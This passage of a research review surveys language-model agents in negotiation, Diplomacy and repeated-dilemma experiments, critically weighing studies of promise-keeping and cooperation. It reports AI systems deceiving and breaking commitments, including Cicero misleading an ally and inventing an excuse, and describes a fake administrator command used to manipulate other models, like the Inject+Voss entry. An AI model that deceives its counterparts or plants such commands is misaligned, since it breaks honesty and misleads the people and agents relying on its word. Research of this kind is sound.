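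Studies disagree about whether more capable models bargain better. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared four models with people and concluded that more capable models do not bargain better, but all four were small OpenAI models, a narrow basis for that claim. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) covers more than 30 models and 5,000 games, and finds that stronger models both increase the total gains and take more from weaker opponents. The gap between models mattered less in treaty bargaining than in dividing items or budgets. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably help, which is another reason to doubt that NegoMate's method would work everywhere.

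*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) gave models their partner's preferences. The models represented these accurately from early on, but this did not reliably get them better deals either. Inject+Voss avoided this problem because its prompt specified exactly what to do with the information it extracted.

### Why averages and equilibria disagree

Most of these contests rank agents by their average score, but the agent with the best average is not always an equilibrium choice.

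Suppose two agents have 20 points to divide, and each uses one of three strategies. Greedy demands 15 and never lowers its demand. Flexible concedes when it has to. Firm refuses very unequal deals but gets a little more than half from Flexible. Greedy and Firm never reach agreement with each other, and neither do two Greedy agents.

| Points earned by | against Greedy | against Flexible | against Firm | Average |
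|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 15 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Flexible | 5 | 10 | 8 | 7.7 |
| Firm | 0 | 12 | 10 | 7.3 |

Flexible has the best average, but if everyone used it, a player could go from 10 points to 15 by switching to Greedy. Everyone using Firm is an equilibrium, because a player who switched would get 8 points with Flexible or 0 with Greedy, instead of 10. Flexible's higher average comes entirely from its 5 points against Greedy, which nobody would choose in a population of Firm agents. The game also has equilibria in which players mix these strategies, and Flexible does as well as any alternative in those equilibria, so an analyst has to say which equilibrium a ranking uses.

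Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, applied this approach to nine versions of language models, along with simpler programs and agents trained by trial and error. The agents divided items that the two sides valued differently. Smithline and colleagues judged the agents in the equilibria of the resulting empirical game by how much a player could gain by switching, how much the two sides earned in total, and whether either side would have preferred the other's share.

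OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o best balanced total gains and fairness, and were the hardest to exploit. Those models are old now, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. The more lasting lesson is that the choice of opponents affects which weaknesses a tournament reveals. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models that might not have appeared in a contest among accommodating language models.

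## Promises and betrayal in Diplomacy, 2022 to 2026

Unlike ANAC, the board game Diplomacy has no rule that holds players to their agreements. Seven powers fight over Europe as it was before the First World War, and a player wins by controlling 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Each turn, the players negotiate, mostly in private, and then secretly write an order for each of their armies and fleets. All the orders take effect at once.

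Chance plays no part and all units are equally strong, so players often need help to advance. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) gives an example in which an army in Burgundy and a rival army in Gascony both try to enter Paris. Neither gets in unless an army in Picardy supports the one from Burgundy, which then wins two to one. The supporting army can belong to another player, who may have promised to help but is free to do nothing or attack instead. Making a promise requires no sacrifice, like announcing an intention in a repeated game.

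### Two ways to make an agreement

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues gave Diplomacy programs a formal way to make contracts without ordinary language. The programs had learned to play by imitating people and then by trial and error, and they could estimate each player's chance of winning from any position. Kramár and colleagues tried two protocols, or procedures for reaching a contract, and every contract covered only the next turn.

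Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract is peace, under which neither side may move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or help anyone else do so. Peace takes effect if both sides propose it. Each program simulates the next turn with and without peace, and proposes peace if peace raises its chance of winning.

Under the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract lists every order that both sides will give. Each player offers one contract to each of the others, then chooses one from all those it has offered or received. Two players have a deal only if they choose the same contract, so one-sided offers tend to fail. The programs rank contracts by multiplying the two sides' expected gains over having no deal, a method called the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose two players each have a 10 percent chance of winning without a deal. A contract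 that raises their chances to 20 and 11 percent scores 10 × 1 = 10, while one that raises both to 14 percent scores 4 × 4 = 16. The programs rank the equal contract higher, although the other adds more to the players' combined chances.

Kramár and colleagues first made all contracts binding. Programs that could make contracts won up to 1.56 times as often as those that could not under the Mutual Proposal protocol, and up to 2.49 times as often under the Propose-Choose protocol. The advantage grew with the number of players who could negotiate.

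Only one player can win, however, so contracts cannot raise everyone's chance of winning. If six negotiators each win 2.49 times as often as one silent player, and every game has a winner, each negotiator wins 15.6 percent of games and the silent player 6.3 percent. An equal share would be 14.3 percent, so the ratio is high mainly because the silent player does so badly.

### What breaking a contract gains

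Kramár and colleagues then let some programs break their contracts. Simple Deviators made deals in the usual way but ignored them when choosing their moves. Conditional Deviators assumed that their partners would keep their contracts, and broke a contract whenever they calculated that they would gain by it. They won two to three times as often as programs that always kept their contracts.

The honest programs were easy victims because they kept making deals with players who had already cheated them. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested two responses. In both, a program acts only against players who have broken a contract with it, and keeps doing so until the game ends.

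A Binary Negotiator refuses all further deals with a player that has broken one. These refusals greatly reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it, but Conditional Deviators could still win more often when few of the other players were Binary Negotiators.

A Sanctioning Agent goes further and tries to make the offender lose. It chooses the move with the highest value of

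own chance of winning − *α* × offender's chance of winning

where *α* sets how much it cares about hurting the offender. Kramár and colleagues used *α* = 1. Suppose one move would leave the Sanctioning Agent with a 20 percent chance of winning and the offender with 30 percent, while another would leave them with 17 and 22 percent. The Sanctioning Agent chooses the 17 percent, giving up 3 points of its own chance to take 8 from the offender. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, each Deviator won much less often than each Sanctioning Agent.

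Neither response harms honest players when they deal with each other, because they never give each other a reason to use it. They can still make contracts and benefit from them.

### A deviator that learns to wait

A Conditional Deviator will break a contract for a slight gain, so it makes enemies early. Kramár and colleagues also built a Learned Deviator, which keeps its contracts until a break would bring a large immediate gain and the other players could do little more to hurt it in return. They tried various thresholds for both conditions, playing more than 40,000 games with each combination. Every game had one Learned Deviator and six Sanctioning Agents. The results for the best thresholds were as follows:

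| Learned Deviator | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn when it broke one | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a break | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of those games it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Wins compared with a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% more | 1.0% more |

The Learned Deviator won more than half of the games in which it broke a contract, but it waited for favourable positions before doing so, so the betrayals may not have caused the wins. Overall, it won only 1.7 percent more often than each Sanctioning Agent, which means 14.5 percent of games compared with 14.3 percent if every game has a winner. Even this small advantage may be partly luck, because Kramár and colleagues picked the best of many combinations.

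Like the Learned Deviator, human players sometimes keep their word until one decisive betrayal late in the game. The Learned Deviator also resembles the entries in Axelrod's first tournament that cooperated until the last two rounds, but it waits for weak opponents instead of a particular round.

### Whether sanctioning pays

Sanctioning benefits a group that faces frequent cheating, since players who never respond lose badly to Conditional Deviators. The benefit to an individual is less clear, because a Sanctioning Agent gives up some of its chance of winning whenever a sanction changes its move. It might do better to let others do the sanctioning, as in Axelrod's norms game, and here no metanorm punishes players who fail to punish.

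Sanctioning Agents lose little by punishing a Learned Deviator, because there is little to punish. But Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was close to an equilibrium, not in one. Agents that kept learning might start to break contracts occasionally, or stop sanctioning when it hurt their own play too much. Bachrach and Kramár warn that this could gradually erode cooperation, and suggest that repeated games between the same players or a reputation system might help.

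Enforcement was also unusually easy for the programs, because each contract stated exactly which moves it allowed and there was never any doubt about who had broken one. People who negotiate in ordinary language can misunderstand each other, and punishing a misunderstanding for the whole game would be a serious mistake.

### Cicero and the dispute over its honesty

In 2022 Meta's Cicero, which negotiated in English, played 40 games in an online Diplomacy league whose members did not know that one player was a program. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* that it averaged 25.8 percent of the available score, against 12.4 percent for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game.

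Cicero's planning component chose moves for Cicero and for the player it was addressing, and a separate language model wrote a message to match. Bakhtin and colleagues say this made Cicero "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to. However, Cicero revised its plan after every message and played the latest version when the turn ended, so a message could be true when Cicero sent it and false a few minutes later. Cicero also discarded messages that were likely to weaken its position, so it could avoid mentioning an attack without lying about it.

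Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, found what they considered clear cases of deception in the game records. In one, Cicero was playing France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised to help England if anyone invaded there, and told Germany once England believed the promise. In another game, a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, and it explained its absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

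The girlfriend story was false, but it looks more like an imitation of how people chat than part of a plan to win. The promise to England is harder to excuse as a change of mind, because Cicero had already agreed with Germany on the attack. But Bakhtin and colleagues say that Cicero considered only how conversation affected the current turn, so it may have had no long-term plan to deceive England. Park and colleagues don't need to show such a plan, because they define deception by patterns of behaviour that create false beliefs. Their examples refute Meta's strongest claim, that Cicero would never intentionally backstab an ally, but cannot show how often Cicero misled people.

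Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, provide better evidence on how often promises were broken. They ran 24 games in which people knew that some of their opponents were programs, and Cicero won 20. An automatic detector found broken commitments in 0.76 percent of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5 percent of people's messages to each other. Yet people suspected that 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. Only about half of the cases the detector flagged were real, and it could not recognise a false promise of a general alliance.

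People were also more willing to lie to Cicero than to each other. They marked about 5 percent of their messages to Cicero as lies (273 messages), compared with about 2 percent of their messages to other people (45 messages).

Talking seems to have contributed little to Cicero's success. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. A copy gained about 0.2 supply centres by sending useful messages about moves instead of random old ones, a difference that could easily be chance. By comparison, it gained 2.8 by playing France instead of Russia. Being able to make agreements had mattered far more to Kramár and colleagues' programs, perhaps because their contracts were binding in that experiment.

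### Language models take over the board

Cicero needed special training on records of human games, but by 2025 general-purpose language models could play from written instructions alone. In June 2025 the online publication Every launched *AI Diplomacy*, in which 18 models took turns playing the seven powers in live-streamed games. Each model could send five messages in a negotiation phase. DeepSeek's R1 told a rival, "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight." Every reported that OpenAI's o3 schemed and manipulated, that Claude models often preferred peace to victory, and that the most successful models lied to and betrayed others.

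In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often models break their word, which memorable moments like these don't show. This was part of a wider evaluation of 13 models. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. The games ended in 1925 at the latest, after 25 game years. A model that survived until then scored 25 points plus one for each supply centre it held, and a winner got an extra point for every year left.

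In an earlier version of their paper, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) report the highest average scores for o3 (41.2), Kimi-K2 (40.6) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (39.5). Larger models generally did better. All of these models are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

Duffy and colleagues measured promise-keeping by having GPT-4o find promises in France's messages and a second copy of GPT-4o judge whether France's orders that turn had kept them. They did this for eight games with each of four models. The first four columns of figures below show how often each model broke each kind of promise. The last two columns give averages of these rates, one weighted by the model's own mix of promises and the other weighting every kind equally.

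| Model | Staying out of a conflict | Defence | Joint attack | Support | Own mix | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% | 34% | 39% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% | 44% | 49% |
| Mistral-Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% | 46% | 52% |
| Kimi-K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% | 51% | 53% |

Kimi-K2 looks the least reliable partly because nearly half of its promises were about joint attacks, which every model usually failed to carry out. Only 5 percent of Mistral-Small's promises were about joint attacks. With an equal mix of promises, the two models are almost equally reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash remains clearly the most reliable.

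Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood how much each promise would limit their strategic freedom, and broke the most restrictive ones. Much of the pattern has a simpler explanation. A model can keep a promise to stay out of a conflict by doing nothing, but to keep a promise of support it must write a correct order. The game rejected between 6 and 14 percent of the models' orders, and support orders were especially error-prone. With the ordinary prompt, Mistral-Small ordered its units to stay in place 58.9 percent of the time. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so it could not distinguish deliberate betrayal from incompetence.

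The judge was also instructed to count suggestions beginning "Let's" or "We should" as possible promises. If France proposed an attack and its neighbour declined, France could appear to break a promise by not attacking. Duffy and colleagues checked the method by comparing three GPT-4o judges on 50 messages. The judges agreed 84 percent of the time, but copies of one model may make the same mistakes.

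The rates of broken promises to stay out of conflicts, between 10 and 30 percent, are therefore better evidence of deliberate betrayal than the overall averages. These figures can't be compared with Cicero's 0.76 percent, because that is a share of all messages, and most messages contained no promise.

The results also do not show that betrayal was necessary for success. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the fewest promises of the four models but scored only about a point less than Kimi-K2, which broke the most. Both scored well above Mistral-Small.

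Duffy and colleagues also describe Kimi-K2 bullying a weaker model and giving in to a stronger one. As France, it threatened Italy and invaded later even though Italy had met its demands. As Turkey, it surrendered Constantinople to o3's Russia and soon lost everything. Duffy and colleagues suggest that it judged its opponents' strength, but it was also playing different countries in different positions, and two games are too few to separate these effects.

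### Replaying a single moment

Full games are expensive and vary a lot, so for some experiments Duffy and colleagues also saved particular positions and replayed them between 30 and 120 times. Each replay covered one phase and required about an eightieth as much text processing as a full game.

In one position, all six other powers, played by Mistral-Small, regarded Turkey as an enemy. Duffy and colleagues told the model playing Turkey to win them over with a particular method, and replayed the negotiations 20 times for each method. Appeals to reason, fairness or empathy rarely worked. Lies improved another power's view of Turkey 11 percent of the time, and sincere apologies also did better than those appeals.

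A fake administrator's command, which ordered the recipient to reply "Yes, my liege," succeeded 31 percent of the time. Inject+Voss exploited the same weakness in the MIT negotiation contest. The experiment shows how easily these models could mislead Mistral-Small, but not how inclined they were to lie, because Duffy and colleagues told them which method to use. It also measured only what the other powers said about Turkey, which they might still have attacked.

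### How much of the betrayal comes from the set-up

The standard prompt told each model to achieve "world domination" and to "expand aggressively". Before the models wrote their orders, another prompt asked them to summarise the moves they had agreed to and "whether you intend to fulfil them", which presented breaking an agreement as an ordinary option. It also warned them that they would not see the full conversation when writing their orders. Some of the promises they broke may therefore have been missing from their summaries.

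Prompts changed how aggressively the models played. Duffy and colleagues wrote three increasingly forceful versions of the prompt, and in the last they told models that their units were "conquistadors, not castle guards." Orders to stay put fell from 58.9 to 24.1 percent of Mistral-Small's total, and Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten as France, up from three. But Duffy and colleagues did not report how often models broke promises under each version, so we don't know whether the forceful prompts also made them less honest.

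The length of the games may matter too, because the prompt gave the final year, after which nobody could retaliate. Kramár and colleagues' Learned Deviator broke its contracts late for a similar reason. If the models were planning ahead, they should have broken more promises towards 1925, but Duffy and colleagues give no rates by year. Reputations also didn't carry over between games, so a model had no reason to protect its own for the next one.

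The scoring gave the models another reason to betray allies. Every captured supply centre was worth a point, whoever had owned it, and breaking a promise carried no penalty unless the victim found a way to respond. A player who shared a draw with a loyal ally got no credit for loyalty. Diplomacy has always rewarded players for breaking promises at the right time, so a model that does so is partly playing the game well.

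The four models faced the same prompts, game length and scoring, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash kept its promises more often than the others, so these conditions cannot fully explain why models break promises. Researchers could use the replay method to measure how much each condition contributes. They could save a position just before negotiations, remove the instruction to expand aggressively or the final date, and count how many promises the model breaks in that turn's orders.

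## Language models in repeated dilemmas and among unfamiliar partners, 2024 to 2026

A player in Diplomacy can break a promise by mistake as easily as on purpose, because the game is complicated and orders often fail. Axelrod's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has only two moves, so it is easier to see how a language model responds to its partner and to the rules.

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025), in *Nicer than Humans*, found that early models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma differently. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people and forgave occasional defections, while Llama 3 was uncooperative unless its opponent always cooperated. Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found that models did well in the repeated dilemma but poorly in games that require coordination.

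### Models among the classic strategies

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven round-robin tournaments that mixed language models with programs such as Tit for Tat. Before each move, a model received the payoffs, its history with that opponent and the chance that the match would end after the round. It then wrote out its reasoning and chose a move. The models made 31,949 of these decisions.

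Six of the tournaments began with two copies each of ten classic strategies, a Google model and an OpenAI model. After each of the five phases, Payne and Alloui-Cros multiplied an entrant's number of copies by the square of its score relative to the average and rounded the result. The table shows how often the newer pair of models cooperated.

| Chance of ending after each round | Average match length | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
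|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | just under 10 rounds | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 4 rounds | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 1.3 rounds | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini's sudden change fits the theory. Against Grim, which answers one defection by defecting in every later round, a player expects 12 points from always cooperating and 8 from always defecting when the game has a 25 percent chance of ending after each round. At 75 percent, the player expects 4 points from cooperating and 5.3 from defecting, so even the harshest retaliation cannot make steady cooperation worthwhile.

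GPT-4o-mini died out after two phases of the 75 percent tournament. By the last phase, 16 of the 24 players were copies of Gemini and the other eight were Suspicious Tit for Tat, which also opens with a defection. Gemini had won, but almost every player was now defecting and earning about 1 point a move.

Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that GPT-4o-mini became more cooperative as matches got shorter, when it should have become less cooperative. Its high cooperation rate is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because GPT-4o-mini never defected first in this tournament and three quarters of matches ended before it could respond to an opponent's move. It failed to adapt to short matches, but it may not have become more trusting.

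The last tournament added Claude 3 Haiku and dropped all the classic strategies except Random and a program that guesses its opponent's strategy and plays the best reply. After an opponent cheated it, Claude cooperated in the next round 63 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 9 percent for Gemini. Each entrant started with four copies. Gemini and the guessing program finished with six each, Claude with five and GPT-4o-mini with three. Forgiveness alone doesn't explain this order, because Claude forgave more often than GPT-4o-mini and still finished ahead of it.

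Gemini cooperated more in this tournament than in any other. Payne and Alloui-Cros attribute this to Gemini recognising that its opponents were intelligent. A simpler explanation is that all three models almost always continued to cooperate once both sides were doing so, and twelve of the twenty players were now language models.

They also argue that the models' written reasoning affected their moves. In one of the rare cases where Gemini cooperated in the 75 percent tournament, it had miscalculated the average match length as four rounds. This suggests that the calculation mattered, though one case can't show how often it does.

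In the six tournaments with the full set of classic strategies, the models' average scores ranked between fourth and ninth out of twelve, though Payne and Alloui-Cros describe the models as highly competitive. Each tournament ran only once. In the 25 percent tournament with the newer models, the population never changed, which Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret as a "sweet spot" for stability. Rounding alone may explain this, because an entrant with two copies had to score about 12 percent above the average to gain a third, or about 13 percent below it to lose one.

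*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) reports better results for language models, which matched or beat the best of the 240 classic strategies they played against. The larger field may have given them more weak opponents to exploit, as a large field did for the trained strategies in Knight and colleagues' largest tournament.

### Models that write whole strategies

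A model can also write a complete strategy before the match, which lets its owner inspect the strategy before using it. Willis, Du and colleagues took this approach in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), partly because earlier research had found that models choosing one move at a time missed simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their moves.

Researchers asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies with each of three prompts. The first prompt described the game directly. The second had the model criticise and rewrite its first attempt. The third disguised the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation. GPT-4o then turned all the strategies into code.

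Willis and colleagues simulated small populations to see which attitude would spread. Each player has one attitude and randomly draws one of that attitude's 25 strategies for each match of 1,000 rounds. After everyone has played everyone else, the simulation selects one player with probability proportional to its total score, and a copy of that player replaces a random player. This repeats until only one attitude is left.

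Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, extended the experiment to four newer models, with populations of twelve and 500 runs per condition. An attitude with no advantage would take over with probability equal to its starting share, so aggressive players who start with eight of the twelve places would win 67 percent of the time by chance. The table shows how often they actually won.

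| Model | Direct prompt | Criticise and rewrite | Disguised game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 59% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 56% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 62% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | 28% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2025 study) | 36% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-4o (2025 study) | 66% | 49% | 35% |

When all three attitudes started out equally common, aggressive strategies took over in at most 27 percent of the newer models' runs, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. The cooperative strategies usually retaliated, so exploiting them gained little. With the direct prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies earned 1.24 points a round against its cooperative ones, which earned 3 points a round against each other.

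Aggressive players did better when there was noise. When each move had a 10 percent chance of being reversed, aggressive players holding eight of the twelve places took over in 52 to 77 percent of runs, depending on the model and prompt.

Zúñiga Bolívar also reports that, from an equal start without noise, the cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. This count is less informative than it looks, because the cooperative and neutral strategies often played almost identically, so chance determined which of them won. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the direct prompt, each strategy won 49 percent of runs.

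The criticise-and-rewrite prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive takeovers from 12 to 59 percent. Zúñiga Bolívar warns that a technique for improving strategies may make aggressive populations more likely. But the rewritten aggressive strategies were also much more cooperative, earning 2.43 points a round against each other, compared with 1.00 for aggressive strategies from the direct prompt. On these figures, the final populations would average roughly 2.6 to 2.8 points a round under either prompt, so the players' scores would change far less than the takeover rate.

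### Why the findings conflict

Payne and Alloui-Cros found Gemini 2.5 Flash more aggressive than a small OpenAI model, as did Zúñiga Bolívar. Other studies suggest that models from the same company don't share such a consistent style. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), agents could give resources to others, and the most successful agents carried over to the next generation. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated most in that experiment and GPT-4o least, with Gemini 1.5 Flash between them.

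*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models in ten-round games and found cooperation rates from 1.5 to 71.5 percent with identical instructions. Anthropic's models were all between 69 and 72 percent, while Google's ranged from 8 to 57 percent. Cooperation therefore depends heavily on the choice of model and can vary widely even among models from the same company.

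The prompt can matter as much as the model. Among the four newer models in the table above, changing the prompt shifted a model's rate of aggressive takeovers by 24 to 47 percentage points, while changing the model and keeping the prompt shifted it by 24 to 34. These figures are hard to reconcile with Zúñiga Bolívar's claim that the company that developed the model is the strongest correlate of the results.

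The studies also measure different things. Payne and Alloui-Cros let models decide whether to cooperate, so their results reflect the models' own inclinations. Willis and colleagues assigned attitudes to the models, so a low rate of aggressive takeovers in their experiment may mean only that a model wrote poor aggressive strategies when asked.

Two details make Zúñiga Bolívar's comparisons less certain. Zúñiga Bolívar used a model from each company to turn that company's strategies into code, whereas Willis and colleagues had used GPT-4o for everything, so differences in coding ability may have affected the results. The 500 runs also reduce only the effect of chance in the simulated evolution, because they all use the same 25 strategies for each attitude. Another 25 from the same model might have behaved differently.

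In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) varied the payoffs, the description of the game, the chance of another round, and whether players knew which round was last. They then compared the models' responses with evolutionary theory and with how people play. All five models adapted sensibly in many of the tests, but none did so in all. A model's cooperation rate under one set of rules is therefore weak evidence of what it will do under another.

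### What agents plan, announce and do

Players in these dilemmas could communicate only through their moves. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let them announce their moves in advance, as players do in Diplomacy, but in games simple enough to leave no doubt about whether they kept their word. Each round has three steps:

1. Every agent privately writes down what it intends to do and what it will tell the others.
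2. The agents announce their moves in turn, each seeing the earlier announcements.
3. After seeing all the announcements, every agent privately chooses its actual move.

The agents then learn what everyone did and rate how much they trust each other. Shi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five, playing six games for ten rounds each.

No model was consistently honest. Claude never broke its word in a game where everyone's reward depended on whoever made the least effort, so misleading the others brought little benefit. But it broke its word 62 percent of the time in a game where one player had to make a sacrifice or everyone would lose. GPT-5.2 broke its word 15 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the game, and Llama 10 to 99 percent.

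In the conditions with the most broken announcements, more than 90 percent of the breaks were already in the models' private plans. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the game where someone had to pay. It had planned only 4.5 percent of its breaks in that game, so it usually changed its plan after receiving the others' announcements.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a written plan may not reflect how a model reaches its decision. They may also have encouraged deception in their prompts by telling each agent to maximise its own outcome and asking separately what it would do and what it would say.

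Some broken announcements harmed no one. In one game, five diners split a bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. Shi and colleagues' payoffs fit a formula in which, if *k* diners order the expensive meal, each of them gets 8 − 1.2*k* points and everyone else gets 3 − 1.2*k*. A diner who switches to the expensive meal gains 3.8 points and lowers each of the other four diners' scores by 1.2. Everyone gets 3 points if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one.

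Five copies of GPT-5.2 broke their announcements 97 percent of the time and earned 2 points each, because they all ordered the expensive meal. Five copies of Llama broke theirs 98 percent of the time but earned 2.99 points each, because they announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones.

Llama did much worse among other models. A single Llama earned 0.82 points a round with four copies of GPT-5.2, which earned 2.37 each. With four copies of Claude it earned 0.02, and they earned 2.62 each. These averages are consistent with the majority always ordering the expensive meal and Llama ordering the cheap one in about a third of rounds with GPT-5.2 and half of rounds with Claude. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated the others' announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude didn't. The gap remained after ten rounds. Llama's losses were larger when it heard all the other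 announcements before making its own.

The result was different when Claude and GPT-5.2 played each other. At first, both usually announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round, they were announcing expensive meals truthfully, and their ratings of each other had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. They had become honest and trusted each other's word, but they cooperated no more than before and still earned only 2 points a round.

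### From Melting Pot to the Concordia Contest

Llama's results show that a test among copies can be badly misleading. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, by Za, Panos and Čuhel, suggests one reason models may cooperate more with copies. They found that models cooperated with copies of themselves because they expected both to choose alike. The models cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices seemed equally likely to match theirs.

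Melting Pot, a benchmark introduced in 2021 for agents that learn by trial and error, tests how agents behave with partners they did not meet in training. It separates the rules of a situation from the population of other players, so researchers can change either one and see whether an agent still does well. It later became the basis for a contest.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the Concordia Contest, a successor for language models held in 2024 at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2, so teams competed through the code they wrote to manage its memory and reasoning.

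The agents described their actions in ordinary language, and another program, the game master, decided what happened next. There were five settings:

- Contestants on a reality show talk and then play short games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma.
- Friends with different favourite pubs try to meet at the same one, which may turn out to be closed.
- Merchants haggle over fruit.
- Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages, which works only if enough of them join.
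- The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders while keeping their own villagers' support.

For two months, teams could submit an agent once a day and see how it scored on public scenarios. The final test used 14 scenarios that the organisers had kept back. These varied the time, place and number of players within the five settings, and introduced unfamiliar partners.

The organisers tested each entry in two modes. In resident mode, copies of the entry outnumbered the organisers' agents. This showed whether the copies could keep cooperating when an outsider tried to exploit them. In visitor mode, the entry joined a group made up mostly of the organisers' agents and had to work out how they behaved.

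Most scenarios rewarded an agent only if it found ways for both itself and others to gain. Some of the hidden scenarios had uncooperative partners, so an agent that cooperated with everyone could lose out.

### A leader that fell to last

Scores from different scenarios were hard to compare, so the organisers ranked the agents by Elo rating. They then played the top five entries against each other and a simple baseline of their own, called Rational Agent.

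| Agent | First-round rating | First-round place, out of 26 | Final rating | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1588 | 1 | 1433 | 6 |
| Fluffyagent | 1577 | 2 | 1538 | 2 |
| Super Agent | 1566 | 3 | 1476 | 4 |
| Cgcal | 1564 | 4 | 1561 | 1 |
| Loss Aversion Agent | 1562 | 5 | 1533 | 3 |
| Rational Agent | 1477 | 16 | 1459 | 5 |

MegaMind, which chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, went from first to last. The winner, Cgcal, looked for common ground among the other agents while tracking its own expected profit. Smith and colleagues also ranked the finalists by three voting methods, all of which placed Cgcal first and MegaMind fourth, so MegaMind's last place depends on the ranking method.

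The first-round lead was also small. With a 26-point Elo lead, MegaMind would be expected to beat the fifth-placed agent only about 54 percent of the time. Cgcal's 128-point lead in the final means it would be expected to beat MegaMind about 68 percent of the time. Luck could explain some of the reversal, but the opponents had also changed, from the organisers' agents to the other leading entries.

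The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale where 1 was the theoretical maximum score in each scenario. Only five entries clearly outperformed Rational Agent.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower where they needed to persuade others, discourage antisocial behaviour, follow conventions, negotiate or coordinate. The best agents differed from Rational Agent mainly in their skill at persuasion. The lowest-scoring agents were particularly bad at discouraging antisocial behaviour, the kind of emergent enforcement that Axelrod's norms game depends on.

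These labels make it hard to isolate any one weakness. Persuasion was listed for every setting except haggling, so an apparent difficulty with persuasion may partly reflect that haggling was easier for other reasons. Gemma 2 also sometimes failed to produce a relevant answer. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the social skills of today's much stronger models.

### Why organisers should hold back the test

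Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones. Public scenarios make this likely because entrants can tune their agents to the particular partners in them. For example, Always Defect is the best entry if all the known partners cooperate unconditionally, but it does badly if the hidden partners play Tit for Tat.

Luck can mislead entrants even if they don't try to exploit anyone. A team that tests 60 equally good versions of its agent and keeps the one with the best public score will usually keep a lucky one. On average, that score will be more than two standard deviations above the agent's expected score, and the advantage disappears in a fresh test.

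Entrants can't tune their agents to secret test scenarios, but they can still tune them to the rules. Since most partners in resident mode were copies, an agent could gain by recognising them, as Southampton's programs did in 2004. One entry, Secret AIgent, tried to detect copies of itself and cooperate with them. Another, Sherlock, used different strategies for the two modes. They came 20th and 23rd, so neither idea worked well here, perhaps because copies running on such a small model were hard to coordinate.

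Hidden scenarios can also be too similar to the public ones. In the Concordia Contest, both came from the same five settings, so the hidden scenarios could not test how an agent would handle an entirely new kind of problem. Another limitation was that the organisers chose the partners. The final partly addressed this because the finalists faced agents that other teams had designed to win.

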